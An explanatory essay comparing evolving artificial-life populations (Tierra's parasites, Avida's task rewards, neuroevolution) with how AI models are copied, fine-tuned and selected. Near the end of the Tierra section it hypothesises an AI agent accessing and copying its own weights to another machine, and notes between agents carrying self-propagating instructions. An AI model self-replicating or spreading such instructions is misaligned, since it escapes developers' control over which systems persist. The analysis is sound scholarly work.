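# Evolved neural agents and self-replicating programs as models of AI populations

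## The two kinds of model and the AI population they stand for

Artificial life is the study of lifelike processes in systems that people build, mostly computer programs but sometimes robots or chemical mixtures. The field got its name around the time of a workshop that the computer scientist Christopher Langton organised at Los Alamos in 1987. Much of its work concerns evolution. A researcher sets up a population of digital individuals, lets them reproduce with small errors, and records what spreads over thousands of generations.

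Such populations have also become evidence in a debate about artificial intelligence (AI). People copy, alter and discard AI models in large numbers, and some writers on AI safety expect selection to act on them as it acts on organisms. AI models have a short history, so much of the evidence about long-run selection has to come from elsewhere. Artificial life provides two kinds of evolving population, self-replicating programs and neural agents, which resemble today's AI in different ways.

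A self-replicating program is a program whose own instructions copy its code. A program forty instructions long might first locate its own beginning and end in the computer's memory, then reserve an empty stretch of the same length. A loop copies the instructions one at a time into the new stretch, and a final instruction starts the copy running alongside the original. If the computer occasionally writes a wrong instruction, the copies begin to differ. Most errors break the loop, so the programs that carry them leave no descendants. Occasionally an error produces a program that finishes its copy sooner, and programs of that type gradually fill the memory. Implicit fitness is reproductive success of this kind, which comes from surviving and copying in an environment with no score.

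A neural agent is a simulated body or robot whose actions an artificial neural network computes. The network consists of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a number, its weight, that fixes how strongly one unit drives the next. A very small network could steer a two-wheeled robot with a light sensor on each side, using four weights, one from each sensor to each wheel:

left wheel speed = a × left light + b × right light

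right wheel speed = c × left light + d × right light

When b and c are large and a and d are close to zero, light on the right speeds up the left wheel, and the robot turns towards the lamp. To find such values, a researcher could start a hundred robots with random weights, time how long each stays near the lamp, and fill the next round with copies of the best twenty, changing each weight slightly at random. This is called neuroevolution. It changes a network by random mutation and selection instead of the gradient training used for modern AI. The time near the lamp is an explicit fitness, a score the experimenter defines to decide which variants reproduce.

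The experimenter's software copies the robot's network, so the copying machinery (whatever performs replication) lies outside the neural agent. A self-replicating program carries at least part of that machinery in its own code. Neural agents do not always need a fitness score, however. In some simulated worlds they reproduce whenever they have gathered enough energy, so their fitness is implicit, as it is for self-replicating programs.

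### Lewontin's conditions and what they leave open

The usual test for whether a population can evolve by natural selection comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin, whose *The Units of Selection* (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. Individuals differ in form, physiology or behaviour (variation). The different types survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness). Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). Lewontin wrote that the population will change while all three conditions hold.

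He later loosened the condition on heredity, so that offspring need only resemble their parents in the trait at issue. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) explains why the looser version is preferable. If tall individuals have more offspring and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if tall and short individuals reproduce equally well from then on. Biologists still dispute how such a recipe should treat changes due to chance, but *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) describes it as a generally accepted summary.

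The conditions allow any mechanism of inheritance, whether genetic or cultural, and any reason for one type to outbreed another. Selection therefore does not require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster.

The three conditions are too general to predict which variant will win, as one of Lewontin's own illustrations shows. The molecular biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed the building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies it, then added a single RNA molecule as a template. The enzyme occasionally made mistakes, which produced mutant molecules. In a mixture short of one building block, a mutant that coped with the shortage replicated faster than the original. In a mixture with a chemical that inhibits RNA synthesis, a different mutant doubled in number every 2.0 minutes, against 4.1 for the original.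 Without the inhibitor, both doubled every 1.0 minute. If supplies lasted, the resistant mutant would gain on the original by a factor of about 40,000 over an hour with the inhibitor, while their ratio would stay the same over an hour without it. Which molecule won therefore depended on what the experimenters put in the tube.

The same is true further from biology. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), in which Dan Hendrycks argues that selection will tend to favour selfish AI systems, lists AI agents as meeting Lewontin's conditions, along with legal systems, languages and car designs. According to the paper, reliable and economical cars sell more, and regulation also influences the designs. So a population can meet the conditions and evolve towards what buyers and regulators want.

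It can also satisfy him and not change at all. Godfrey-Smith adapts an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon, with twelve individuals who differ in some trait such as wealth. The richer ones have more children, and richer parents tend to have richer children. But some children end up poorer than their parents, by just enough that the next generation has the same distribution of wealth as the last. An equation named after George Price separates the two effects:

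ΔZ̄ = Cov(w, Z) + E_w(ΔZ)

Here Z is the trait, ΔZ̄ is the change in its average from one generation to the next, and w is an individual's number of offspring divided by the population average. The covariance measures how much individuals with more of the trait tend to have more offspring. The last term is the average difference in the trait between offspring and parent, with each parent weighted by w. With Godfrey-Smith's numbers, the covariance is +0.11 and the last term is −0.11, so they sum to zero.

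For AI models the transmission term may well be the larger of the two, because developers deliberately change a model between one generation and the next. Godfrey-Smith thinks selection can still act on a population when variation is directed, even towards what is useful, though it may then explain less of the outcome. He also sees no theoretically important difference between natural and artificial selection. For heredity, he requires only that parent and offspring be more alike than individuals picked at random from the two generations, and AI models easily meet this requirement. It is therefore easy to show that selection can operate on AI models, but harder to say what it would produce, because that depends on facts about the population.

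### How AI models are made, copied and dropped

A modern AI model is a neural network like the robot's, but often with billions of weights instead of four. Its developers set those weights by gradient descent. For each batch of training examples, they compute how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, then shift every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. They repeat this many times and end up with a file of numbers. A variant is a distinct set of weights or code, and an instance is one running copy of it. A company can load a single variant onto thousands of machines and start a new instance for each conversation or task, all with exactly the same weights.

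Most new variants start from old ones. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller and more specific set of data. Quantization stores the weights at lower precision, so that the model runs on cheaper hardware, and an adapter adds a small set of extra weights to a model that otherwise stays as it was. Merging combines two or more models into one, for example by averaging their weights. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) defines the fine-tuning relation formally. In slightly simplified notation, a child's weights are

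θ_child = FT(θ_parent, D)

where FT is the fine-tuning procedure and D the data for a single task. Repeating the step yields a tree: at the root stands a pretrained model that nobody has fine-tuned, and every other model has exactly one parent. A merged model has several parents and does not fit into the tree.

People decide which variants persist. A laboratory chooses which of its trained candidates to release and when to withdraw an older model. Outside developers choose which model to build on, and users choose which to use. Downloads from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, partly reflect their choices. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) breaks down these downloads by how developers had derived the model. Supervised fine-tuning accounted for 21%, continued pretraining for 16% and quantization for 4%. Downloads are a loose measure of reproductive success, but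 each one does create a copy of a model.

### Inheritance among two million models

The most thorough attempt to treat these models as a biological population uses the same site. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected records of 1.86 million models and drew family trees from the links developers had logged between models and their parents. One family, descended from IBM's language model Granite 3.1, has 147 members over five generations. The base model has eighteen children, five fine-tuned and thirteen quantized. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, have children.

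Laufer and colleagues measured resemblance by using each model's metadata as a stand-in for its DNA. This metadata is the short structured text that Hugging Face keeps about a model, covering its licence, task, supported languages, software and various tags. They turned each text into a list of numbers, one per term, with high numbers for terms that are frequent in that text and rare in the others. They then computed the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 0 for texts with no terms in common and approaches 1 for texts with the same terms in the same proportions. They compared parents with children, siblings with siblings, and more distant relatives, using only fine-tuning links. Five other measures of resemblance, some based on the longer documentation pages known as model cards, gave the same general pattern.

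Related models were much more alike than models picked at random, as heredity requires. But siblings resembled each other more than either resembled its parent, the opposite of what random mutation would produce in an asexual biological population. For example, a child's licence differs from its parent's in about 15% of the recorded cases, so parent and child share a licence about 85% of the time. If the changes were independent, two siblings would share one only 72 to 75% of the time, because either might have changed. Siblings can be closer to each other than to their parent only if children tend to change in the same direction.

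Laufer and colleagues found such directions in individual traits. Licences moved from restrictive and commercial terms to permissive ones, at times in apparent breach of the parent's terms. Language support narrowed, mostly to English. The stated task changed in 23% of parent–child pairs, and 95% of those changes fitted a single ordering, roughly from low-level processing of text or speech through translation and generation to classification. They suggest that pressure from the market and from developers' habits caused these changes. Much of this could be change in transmission, in the Price equation's terms, since developers may all be making the same alteration to their copies, whether or not the altered copies have more offspring.

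It is less clear how much this tells us about the models themselves. A developer can change a licence without changing any weights. Software also accounts for some of the uniformity. About 30% of derivative models have a card with a phrase such as "automatically generated", and the paper attributes this to the packages people use for fine-tuning. If the same package fills in the metadata of every child, siblings will have similar metadata whatever their behaviour. Comparing weights could even reverse the finding, because two children that each move a distance d from their parent in unrelated directions end up about 1.4d apart, further than either is from the parent. The records also leave out closed models and any parentage that developers did not log, and each size of a model counts as a separate family.

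Laufer and colleagues also set merges aside. They compare merging to sexual reproduction, since a merged model has two or more parents, and they found it much rarer than other ways of deriving a model. Merging would matter more if it became more common, because it can combine traits from lineages that developed separately, which fine-tuning a single parent cannot do.

A second analysis of the same records looks at a trait closer to what a model can do. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026) traces vision-language models, which take in images along with text. Of 22,928 recorded fine-tunes of text-generation models, only 50 produced a vision-language model. When the parent was already a vision-language model, about 66% of the children were too, and such parents accounted for 94.5% of all vision-language models that came from fine-tuning.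 About 60% of vision-language releases had no recorded parent, but Cebrian notes that many vision-language models reuse an existing text model as a component, so a missing parent does not mean that the developer started from nothing. The ability seems to have entered the population when developers assembled new systems, and then spread by descent. Self-replicating programs have no counterpart to that assembly step, since any new ability has to come through their own line of descent.

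### Many instances, few variants

The trees on Hugging Face contain a great many variants, but a company that builds the most advanced models can run many agents on few models. An agent here is a model that carries out a task over many steps using software tools. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed in September 2026 that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on its main internal platform. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* both give this figure. Neither outlet gives the number of distinct models behind the 30,000, but it is almost certainly tiny by comparison, since a company does not train a separate model for each agent.

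Thirty thousand instances of one set of weights have no heritable differences in the weights, whereas a biologist would assume some among 30,000 organisms. The instances still behave differently, because they have different instructions and tasks and because a model usually picks its words with some randomness. But if a supervisor shuts down an instance that behaves badly, the next one starts from the same file with the same tendencies, so selection among instances doesn't change the weights. It can change whatever else passes from one instance to another. If an agent's notes or prompts go to its successors, and some notes spread more than others, Lewontin's conditions may hold for the notes.

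Philosophers of biology call the thing that gets copied a replicator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* describes an interactor as something that deals with its environment as a cohesive whole, in a way that causes some replicators to be copied more than others. For an AI system, the weights are the replicator and the running instance is the interactor. Instances succeed or fail, but a decision to keep, retrain or retire applies to a variant.

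A measure that Cebrian applies to the parents of vision-language models shows how far a headcount can mislead. It is the effective number of types,

N_eff = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

where each p is the share of one type. Imagine that three variants account for 80%, 15% and 5% of the 30,000 agents. The effective number is then about 1.5. If each of the 30,000 had its own weights, it would be 30,000.

### Five points of comparison

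Five features of a population bear on whether its evolution is a guide to that of AI models.

1. How behaviour is represented. A self-replicating program's behaviour lies in a list of instructions, where one wrong symbol can be fatal. A neural agent's lies in weights, where a small change usually has a small effect. A language model has weights as well, with a layer of written instructions on top.
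2. How behaviour is learned. Random mutation tries changes blindly and keeps what works. Gradient descent computes which changes will lower the error before it makes them.
3. Where fitness comes from. It can be explicit, as with the robot's time near the lamp, or implicit, as with the program that fills the memory. AI models face explicit scores in training and testing, and after release they depend on whether people go on using them.
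4. How large and how varied the population is. Here the number of variants counts for more than the number of instances.
5. Whether designers and markets do the selecting. A laboratory can retire a model because of a trait it dislikes, and it can do so on the strength of a test, before the trait has affected anyone outside. A computer's memory in which programs copy themselves does nothing of the kind.

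An evolved population is a good analogue for AI when it shares the causes that produce the result in question. Similar trends can have different causes. On Hugging Face, a parent's model card is on average about twice as long as its child's, at least partly because fine-tuning software writes the cards. Self-replicating programs can also get shorter over the generations, but they do so because a shorter program finishes its copy sooner. Model cards would grow again as soon as someone rewrote the template, and the evolution of short programs gives no reason to expect that reversal.

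A population that looks nothing like AI can also share a relevant cause with it. Spiegelman's RNA had no behaviour and no neural network, but an enzyme from outside copied it, as outside machines copy a language model, and the experimenters controlled what else went into the tube. The RNA is a closer match for a language model than a self-replicating program is in terms of who controls replication, but it is irrelevant to how a network comes to deceive or cooperate.

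## Tierra: programs that copy themselves

In Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray built at the University of Delaware around 1990, programs do most of their own copying, whereas Spiegelman's RNA needed an outside enzyme. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) started with a single program eighty instructions long and found parasites, resistant hosts and cooperating groups among its descendants. Steen Rasmussen had tried something similar shortly before by adding mutation to Core War, a game in which programs compete for a computer's memory. Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues (2013), in *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, report that mutation made many of Rasmussen's programs too unstable for experiments, and they credit Ray with the first successful experiments of this kind.

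Ray wanted fitness to be implicit, because he thought selection by a built-in criterion could never be as creative as natural selection. Programs that copied themselves could benefit from tricks he would never have thought of.

### A computer built for evolution

Tierra is a simulated computer that runs as software on a real one. Its programs are only data to the real machine, so they cannot escape and spread. Ray thought this precaution necessary because a virus whose code kept changing would be hard to eradicate. The simulation also let him design a machine language that tolerates mutation. In an ordinary machine language, almost any random change breaks the program.

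The memory, which Ray called the soup, holds about 60,000 instructions. There are only 32 different instructions, each written in five bits, so flipping a bit always turns one valid instruction into another, though often a useless one. None of them contains a number. Core War instructions do, so although some versions of its language have just ten commands, Ray put the total at about 10¹¹ different instructions when the numbers are counted.

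Ordinary programs jump to a numbered address, but a Tierran program jumps to a pattern of instructions. Two of the 32 instructions, written here as 0 and 1, do nothing when executed, and a short run of them after a jump serves as a label, such as 0001. The system searches outward in both directions for the nearest complementary label, 1110, and continues running the program from there. The search usually extends 200 to 400 instructions, far enough to reach a neighbouring program's code.

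A program can write only to its own block of memory and to one other block that it has requested for its offspring, but it can read or execute any other program's code.

Each program has its own simulated processor, and the system gives every processor a slice of time in turn. When the memory is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts removing programs from the front of a queue. New programs join at the back, so the risk of death rises with age. Programs generally move forward when they cause errors and back when they successfully execute either of two difficult instructions, so faulty programs tend to die early. The reaper takes away a program's processor and its claim to memory but leaves its code in place.

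Tierra introduces mutations by flipping a random bit somewhere in the soup about once for every 10,000 instructions executed. It also flips a bit in a new copy about once for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, or once in every 12 to 31 offspring of an eighty-instruction program. Instructions also sometimes misfire, for example by adding 2 where they should add 1. Once parasites have evolved, they scramble code between programs so thoroughly that evolution continues even without any of these errors. Ray suspected that the scrambling happens because parasites cannot distinguish living code from dead or half-finished code.

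### From the ancestor to the cheats

Ray wrote the first program, the ancestor, to test the simulator, and gave it only the ability to copy itself. It measures itself by finding the labels that mark its beginning (1111) and end (1110), then requests a block of memory of that size and calls its copy procedure, labeled 1100. The ancestor executes 839 instructions to make its first copy and 813 to make each later one, because it measures itself only once. About 375 of these programs fill the memory within 400,000 instructions.

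A flipped bit cannot directly change a program's length, but it can make the program measure itself wrongly and produce offspring of a different size. Under selection for small size, programs shrank considerably, and the smallest that could still copy itself unaided had 22 instructions. Some programs gained speed in ways other than shrinking. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray examined a program from the end of a run of fifteen billion instructions. Its loop performed the copying step three times on each pass, which reduced the overhead of testing and jumping back. Human programmers also use this technique, which they call unrolling the loop.

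A single flipped bit can produce the first parasite. If the third symbol in the copy procedure's label changes, 1100 becomes 1110, the label for the end of the program. A program with this error finds its end about halfway along, measures itself as 45 instructions long and copies only those. Its offspring has no copy procedure, so it cannot reproduce alone. But if an ancestor is within range, the offspring's search for a copy procedure finds the ancestor's. The offspring's processor then runs that code with the offspring's own address and length, producing another 45-instruction program. The parasite does not harm its host directly, but it competes with it for memory and processor time. Such parasites typically appear within the first few million instructions of a run.

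Resistant hosts with 79 instructions then evolved. When Ray placed one 45-instruction parasite between two of them, it reproduced a little before dying out, although the same parasite coexisted indefinitely with the ancestor. Populations of 79-instruction programs sometimes kept parasites out for long periods, until a 51-instruction parasite overcame their resistance. It descended from the 45-instruction parasite in one step, when seven new instructions replaced one old one. Fourteen other 51-instruction genotypes failed against the resistant host.

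Another kind of host, the hyper-parasite, uses parasites' processors to copy itself. It also has 80 instructions, 19 of them different from the ancestor's. When a parasite's processor runs the hyper-parasite's copy procedure, the procedure ends by jumping into the hyper-parasite's own reproduction loop instead of returning to the parasite's code. This loop measures the hyper-parasite and stores its address and length in the parasite's processor, which from then on makes copies of the hyper-parasite.

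Hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct, and were then replaced by programs of 61 instructions that can copy themselves only in groups. To measure itself again, such a program jumps to a label at the end of its code instead of the beginning. If a similar program sits just before it in memory, the jump lands near the end of that neighbour's code, and execution continues into the start of the first program. Programs that rely on each other like this can use shorter labels, which partly explains why they were 24% shorter than the ancestor. A cheat of 27 instructions then invaded. It sits between two cooperators and intercepts the jump, loads its own address and length into the processor, and sends the processor on to a cooperator that copies the cheat. Ray estimated that this sequence took about a billion executed instructions, or about 17 hours on his faster computers.

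Ray attributed the cooperation to the genetic uniformity that the hyper-parasites left behind, which he described as a high genetic relationship between individuals. When biologists use relatedness to explain altruism, they mean how much more likely two interacting individuals are to share a gene than two drawn at random. In a uniform population that difference is close to zero, because everyone is equally alike, so what Ray described is not quite relatedness in this sense. The cooperators also lose very little by letting a jump run off the end of their code. Uniformity probably helped simply because most neighbours carried the right label.

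### Why the parasite wins while hosts are common

The ancestor's 813 instructions per copy come to about ten for each instruction copied. If a parasite pays the same rate for its 45 instructions, a copy costs it

813 × 45/80 ≈ 457 instructions.

When every program gets equal slices of processor time, the parasite therefore makes about 1.78 copies for each copy the ancestor makes. The web page *parasites* (Ray, 1996) likewise describes parasites as replicating almost twice as fast as their hosts.

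The advantage depends on finding a host. If only a share h of the parasites have a copy procedure within range and the rest fail to reproduce, parasites reproduce on average at 1.78h times the ancestor's rate, so they fall behind once h drops below about 56%. Hosts may have to become quite rare before this happens. If each parasite has six programs within range and hosts are scattered at random, 56% of parasites still have a host nearby when only 13% of the population are hosts. In practice parasites should fall behind sooner, because a failed search also counts as an error and moves the parasite forward in the reaper's queue.

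Ray saw the cycles this reasoning predicts when he switched mutation off and kept the two types together. Parasites increased until hosts were scarce, then died off, and the hosts recovered. Standish, in *Tierra's missing neutrality*, similarly describes an equilibrium in which parasites displace hosts until there are too few hosts for all the parasites, and the two types then reproduce at the same effective rate.

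Parasites also changed which hosts survived. In one experiment, Ray started with hosts of twenty sizes, and after 30 million instructions only the eight smallest sizes remained. When he repeated the experiment with a parasite added, sixteen sizes remained after 35 million instructions, including the parasite's.

### Changing the rule on processor time

In Ray's earliest experiments, equal slices made short programs reproduce faster. He later added a setting, SlicePow, that makes a program's share of processor time proportional to

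length^SlicePow.

When SlicePow is 0, every program gets the same processor time. When it is 1, a program twice as long gets twice as much time, which exactly offsets the extra copying. If a host is always in range, the parasite copies itself at (80/45)^(1 − SlicePow) times the ancestor's rate.

| SlicePow | Parasite copies per ancestor copy, host always in range | Share of parasites that must have a host in range to keep pace |
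|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.78 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | cannot keep pace |

At a setting of 1, a parasite gains nothing by dropping its copy procedure and is worse off whenever no host is near. A hyper-parasite still benefits, because using another program's processor helps at any setting. Standish (2018), in *Complexity of Networks (reprise)*, recorded networks of around a hundred interacting types even at a setting of 0.95. But the communities whose ecology Ray studied in detail all ran under selection for small size, and parasites were numerous in them.

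The setting also determines whether programs get longer or shorter. Russell Standish, in *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra*, found that programs got shorter when the setting was below about 0.9. At 1, they grew until one program took up more than half the memory and could no longer reproduce, which ended the run. Ray's runs with a size-neutral rule were less extreme. Program lengths stayed in the eighties until between 178 million and 1.44 billion instructions had been executed, then jumped to between 400 and 800 within another million or two. When he favoured large programs, one run produced genomes of more than 23,000 instructions.

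Standish's *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* (2003) follows a size-neutral run in which programs grew from 80 to 526 instructions with no sign of increasing complexity, measured by how much of the code affected behaviour. When Standish tested settings from 0.9 to 1, the most complex programs appeared at around 0.95, but this was a small pilot study without significance tests. MacTierra, a version of the system for Macintosh computers, has an option to counter large programs that use little of their code by giving more time to programs that use a larger share.

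These results qualify Ray's claim that the programs determine their own fitness. Nobody scores the programs, and none of Ray's rules mentions parasites or cheats, but the system's designer still decides what makes a program reproduce faster. Changing one exponent can remove the benefit that made the first parasite successful, even if the ancestor and the mutations stay the same. The system's manual, *Tierra.doc 17-3-98 documentation for the Tierra Simulator* (Ray, 1998), lists three mutation rates, disturbances, the size of the memory and the spatial distribution of programs among the things experimenters can set. Standish later changed the rule for requesting memory so that very large programs could not end a run so quickly. Ray himself wrote that the operating system and the instruction set determine which interactions are possible.

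### Where the copying code lies

The parasite could drop half its code because each program contained its own copying code, which other programs could execute. The 45-instruction parasite would have left no offspring if Ray had prevented programs from executing each other's code. If the operating system had done all the copying, there would have been no copying code to drop and no need for a host. In Avida, each program runs in protected memory, so researchers have to build in a way for parasites to enter their hosts.

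Another of Ray's experiments supports this account. He cut the ancestor by hand into two partial programs, of 46 and 64 instructions, each missing some of the code needed for copying. They could reproduce only together, because each ran the other's code for the part it lacked. He did not know whether such pairs ever evolve unaided.

Tierra's parasites save time by dropping their copying procedure and using a neighbour's. Variants of an AI model cannot do this, because outside software normally copies the model's weights, which contain no copying procedure. AI models, like the parasites, depend on copying code that lies elsewhere, but Tierra's hosts compete with their parasites and can evolve resistance. A file-copying program does neither, and it does not become scarce when models multiply. Ray held that in any computer model of evolution, whatever is responsible for replication determines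 fitness. By that rule, the fitness of AI models depends mainly on the people who decide which files to copy. This weakens the case for citing Tierra's parasites as a direct warning about AI, as some writers were still doing in 2026.

Adapters look more like parasites, because they are small and don't work without the larger model they modify. However, an adapter uses the larger model's ability to process language, whereas a Tierra parasite uses its host's copying code. Outside software copies both the adapter and the model, and a popular adapter may well lead people to make more copies of the model it needs.

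The comparison would be closer if an AI agent could access its own weights and had another computer to copy them to. It could then copy itself, and its copies would inherit the tendency and ability to do so through the weights. A parasite like Ray's would still gain less. A Tierran program that loses its copy procedure gets shorter, so it reproduces faster at low SlicePow. A neural network that loses a skill keeps the same number of weights, so its file takes just as long to copy. A parasitic agent would have to save something else, such as the time and computing power that other agents spend on finding machines.

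Exploitation also requires more than one variant. The sample screen in Tierra's manual shows 356 living programs with 178 distinct genotypes. Thousands of agents running on the same weights have no rival weights to exploit, whatever instructions they are given.

Text that passes between agents may be a closer match to Tierra's programs than weights are. A note can include an instruction to pass it on, and any agent that reads the note might follow it. The copying instruction is then part of what gets copied, and other notes can use it to spread. Suppose one note contains an instruction to copy a whole shared file to an agent's successors. As long as notes of this kind remain common, a second note in the file can leave out the instruction, and so be shorter, and still spread, much as the 45-instruction program did. Being shorter would help only if agents had limited room for notes or tended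 to drop long ones. The developers who design the agents' memory control both of those conditions, much as Ray controlled processor time.

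## Avida: self-copying programs rewarded for tasks

Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and Titus Brown created Avida at the California Institute of Technology in 1993 and modelled it on Tierra. As in Tierra, programs copy themselves one instruction at a time, and copying errors supply the variation. But each Avida program runs in its own protected memory, so unlike Ray's parasites in Tierra, it cannot execute a neighbour's copy procedure. Programs also earn extra processor time by solving small problems that the experimenter chooses. In an interview for O'Neill's *Digital Evolution* (2003), Adami called these rewards the most important difference from Tierra.

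### A grid of separate programs

Each Avida program occupies one cell of a grid that wraps around at its edges. When a program has copied itself, the system puts the offspring in a nearby cell and removes any program already there. In the first version, the offspring replaced the oldest program in the neighbourhood. Later versions usually choose at random among the parent's cell and the eight around it, so an offspring sometimes replaces its parent.

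Tierra's reaper queue covered the whole memory, so an efficient new program could displace others anywhere. Adami and Brown argued in *Evolutionary Learning in the 2D Artificial Life System "Avida"* that this made populations too uniform and sometimes left them stuck with one mediocre type. In Avida, an improvement has to spread from cell to cell, which gives other types time to change. Adami and Brown compared how long genotypes lasted in the two systems and found that old genotypes were relatively more common in Avida.

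The programs still contain part of the copying machinery. In *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm*, C G, LaBar and colleagues (2017) tested all of the roughly 209 billion possible eight-instruction programs and found 914 that could copy themselves, while no seven-instruction program could. All 914 contain the same three instructions, which reserve memory, copy one instruction and split off the offspring. A program that loses any of the three leaves no descendants.

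### How tasks turn into offspring

Adami and Brown first rewarded programs for adding two whole numbers. An average program received 30 units of processor time per round, and a correct sum earned 100 more. They also gave smaller bonuses for intermediate steps, such as 7 units for reading a number. They wrote that the task was "entirely at the control of the experimenter".

Later studies mostly use nine logic operations on strings of 32 binary digits. A program reads one or two random strings, manipulates them and outputs a result. If all 32 digits are correct for one of the nine operations, the system multiplies the program's merit, which starts at 1, by that operation's fixed reward. The system rewards each operation only once in a program's lifetime. The only logic operation in the instruction set is nand, which gives 0 where both inputs are 1 and 1 everywhere else, so programs have to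 build the other operations out of nands. The reward doubles with each additional nand an operation needs, from 2 for one nand to 32 for five.

The system hands out processor time in proportion to genome length times merit. A program's replication rate, relative to the others in the population, is therefore

replication rate = (genome length × merit) / (instructions executed per offspring).

Including genome length has the same effect as setting SlicePow to 1 in Tierra, so a program gains little by shrinking.

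The ancestor in the best-known Avida experiment had 50 instructions and executed 189 to produce an offspring, so its rate was 50 × 1 / 189 ≈ 0.26. Suppose a mutant of the same length performs NOT, which flips every digit and has a reward of 2, but must execute 200 instructions to produce an offspring. Its rate is 50 × 2 / 200 = 0.50, or 1.89 times the ancestor's, even though it copies itself less efficiently.

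That advantage is only relative to other programs. Avida measures time in updates, during which programs execute an average of 30 instructions each. If half the population are ancestors and half are mutants, an ancestor gets 20 instructions per update and a mutant gets 40, so the ancestor takes about 9.5 updates to reproduce and the mutant takes 5. Once the mutants have taken over, each gets 30 instructions per update and takes 6.7 updates to reproduce. The ancestors took 6.3 when they made up the whole population, so the population now reproduces slightly more slowly.

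Rewards multiply, so a program that performs all nine operations has a merit of 2²⁵, or about 33.5 million, while small gains in copying efficiency are worth a few per cent. *Evolution of genetic organization in digital organisms* describes the result as a mixture of an intrinsic criterion, self-reproduction, and an external one that the researcher provides. Programs still succeed only by copying themselves, as implicit fitness requires, but an explicit score sets how fast they run.

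### The evolution of EQU

The hardest of the nine operations is EQU, short for "equals". It compares two strings and outputs 1 wherever they match. With four digits instead of 32, and inputs A = 1100 and B = 1010, one way to compute it with five nands is:

| Step | Output | Operation this output would earn a reward for |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A nand B | 0111 | NAND (2) |
| 2. A nand A | 0011 | NOT (2) |
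| 3. B nand B | 0101 | NOT (2) |
| 4. step 2 nand step 3 | 1110 | OR (8) |
| 5. step 1 nand step 4 | 1001 | EQU (32) |

Every intermediate result is the answer to a simpler rewarded operation. A program also needs instructions to move the numbers around, and the shortest EQU program the researchers could write by hand had 19 instructions.

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used EQU to study how evolution produces a feature too complex to appear in one step. The experiment started with 50 populations of 3,600 copies of the ancestor each. Of the ancestor's 50 instructions, 15 copied the program and the other 35 did nothing. No single mutation could enable it to perform even the simplest of the nine operations. After 100,000 updates, or about 16,000 generations at the ancestor's rate of copying, 23 of the 50 populations had evolved EQU.

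In the control, Lenski and colleagues ran 50 populations in which only EQU earned a reward. None evolved EQU, even though they went through more genotypes on average, about 21.5 million each compared with 12.2 million in populations rewarded for all nine operations. Without rewards for simpler operations, selection did not preserve the pieces a program could use to build EQU.

No single reward was indispensable, however. The researchers also tried 36 reward schemes that each left out one or two of the eight simpler operations, with ten populations per scheme. EQU evolved at least once under every scheme, and in 124 of the 360 populations overall (34%). With the full set of rewards it evolved in 46% of populations, a difference that could be due to chance.

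The researchers also traced one successful line of descent mutation by mutation. EQU first appeared at the 111th genetic change. Of these changes, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. The 110th destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever had that genotype, and one of them produced a mutant that gained EQU but lost AND. If copying efficiency hardly changed, losing NAND halved fitness, gaining EQU multiplied it by 32 and losing AND divided it by 4, so fitness ended about four times higher than before the two mutations. When the researchers reversed the harmful 110th mutation, EQU disappeared, so that solution had depended on it. They found the same in two other populations.

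In 20 of the 23 successful populations, the mutation that produced EQU also removed at least one operation the parent could perform. Twenty of the 23 mutations would have been harmful if EQU had earned no reward. Selection favored these mutations despite the losses because the researchers had made EQU worth more than the operations lost.

Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding simpler operations. They replied that evolutionary theory requires such rewards, since complex features should evolve only where simpler ones are useful. The evolutionary biologist Francisco Ayala objected to digital evolution more broadly, telling O'Neill that computers can return only what people put into them. His objection is too broad for the EQU experiment, because the researchers specified the operations and their rewards but not the programs, and each successful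 population evolved its own solution. In the 23 programs that first performed EQU, the operation depended on between 17 and 43 instructions. Still, the researchers chose the rewards, so the experiment cannot show how often an undesigned environment would reward the right intermediate steps.

### Parasites under the researchers' rules

Parasites did not arise in Avida as they did in Tierra. Adami wrote in *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life* that the standard system had virtually no co-evolution, because its designers wanted to understand a single population in a uniform environment first. Programs still harmed each other, since every birth on a full grid removed a program and every bonus left less processor time for the others.

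Zaman, Meyer and colleagues later added parasites themselves, injecting 400 into each host population after 2,000 updates (*Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, 2014). A parasite is a self-replicating program that runs inside a host. It can infect a host only if both perform at least one of the same logic operations. It then takes 80% of the host's processor time, so the host needs five times as long to reproduce. A second parasite cannot enter the same host.

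All of these conditions are rules of the simulation. The infection rule is not based on the programs' code, and a parasite and its host rarely use the same instructions for the operation they share. Fortuna and colleagues mention other infection rules that researchers can substitute. Strona, Bradshaw and colleagues (2023), in *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities*, state that free-living programs in Avida cannot evolve into pathogens, or pathogens into free-living programs.

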